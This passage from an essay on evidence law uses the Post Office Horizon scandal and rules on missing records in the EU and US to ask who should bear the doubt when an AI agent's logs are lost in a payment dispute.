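The archive could still be useful when someone examined it closely. In 2012, records for a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire, appeared to show that the subpostmaster had reversed a customer's bill payment. The subpostmaster denied it. Fujitsu's detailed logs showed that Horizon had generated the reversal itself after a connection failed, but the standard extract didn't make this clear. A Post Office investigator warned in 2013 that prosecutors might misread such data. When the Court of Appeal reviewed 42 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office hadn't obtained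 the audit data in many of the cases.

Records of Fujitsu's own interventions were much poorer. According to the 2019 judgment, no logs of its most powerful user accounts existed from before October 2009. Until July 2015, those logs showed only when somebody had logged on or off, not what they did. The lack of any record of tampering was therefore no evidence that a branch's accounts were untouched.

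The Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions. It found that the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating a shortfall shown on screen as a real loss that the accused had to disprove. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in May 2024. The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams reported in July 2025 that senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors. Paul Patterson, Fujitsu's head in Europe, had told the inquiry that the company knew of bugs from 1999 and that witness statements for the courts had left them out.

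Signatures and outside checkpoints could have exposed changes to old entries, but not shortfalls caused by bugs. The subpostmasters also needed the error reports, a record of who had altered what, and someone required to examine both.

### Who should bear the doubt when a record is missing?

Suppose the purchasing firm has lost its log for the hour of the payment, as another firm lost the authorisation server's log for email tx-31. Under the approach in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the auditor would report that the question is undecidable and treat the lost log as a separate failing. The paper doesn't settle who should bear the uncertainty, but a court must, because one side has to lose.

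The main argument for resolving doubt against the record keeper is that the firm controls the recorder. The firm chose it, can afford a second one, and knows about its faults, while the supplier can't see any of this. If a missing log helped the firm, the firm would also have a reason to lose logs that incriminate it.

Some laws already work this way. Under Article 72 of the EU's 2015 payment services directive, if a customer denies having authorised a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated and accurately recorded the payment and that no technical fault affected it. The bank's record that someone used the customer's card or login isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. Banks can exclude this rule in contracts with larger businesses, so the purchasing firm might not benefit. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers software placed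 on the market after 9 December 2026, lets a court presume that a product was defective if the maker disobeys an order to disclose relevant evidence. Individuals can claim under it for injury and some kinds of damage, but the firm couldn't use it to recover its 48,000 euros.

There are good arguments against treating every gap in the logs as guilt. Logs get lost in honest accidents, so such a rule will sometimes produce a false finding. It also gives people a reason to make claims about the hours for which no log survives. Firms might respond by recording everything, which would reduce the privacy of employees and customers, or by promising no logs at all. And in a criminal trial, the prosecution must still prove its case, even if the defendant was supposed to keep the missing log.

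Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party loses electronic records that it should have preserved and nobody can replace them, the court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The court may tell a jury to presume that the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. This requirement protects careless firms fairly well, because intent is hard to prove when the log is missing.

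A missing entry can also help the party that kept the log. Rule 803(7) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party use the absence of an entry to show that something didn't happen, provided the records were regularly kept and nothing suggests they are untrustworthy. If the purchasing firm cites the lack of a log entry as evidence that its agent never sent an order, the supplier should ask whether anyone has compared the log with an independent record.

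A fair rule could shift the burden in stages. The US rules committee is holding a draft rule of this kind, 901(c), in reserve for suspected AI forgeries. The challenger would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding of forgery, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. For agent logs, the first step is unfair unless the challenger can see the evidence. In 2020, a group of British lawyers and computer scientists proposed that parties relying on computer records should disclose known errors, security reviews and system changes at the outset, which is the information Castleton would have needed.

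The burden should also cover only what the missing record would have settled. If the purchasing firm accuses its supplier of planting the account number but can't produce the invoice its agent read, the firm should lose on that point. But the missing hour shouldn't make the firm liable for a second payment that doesn't appear on the bank's statement.
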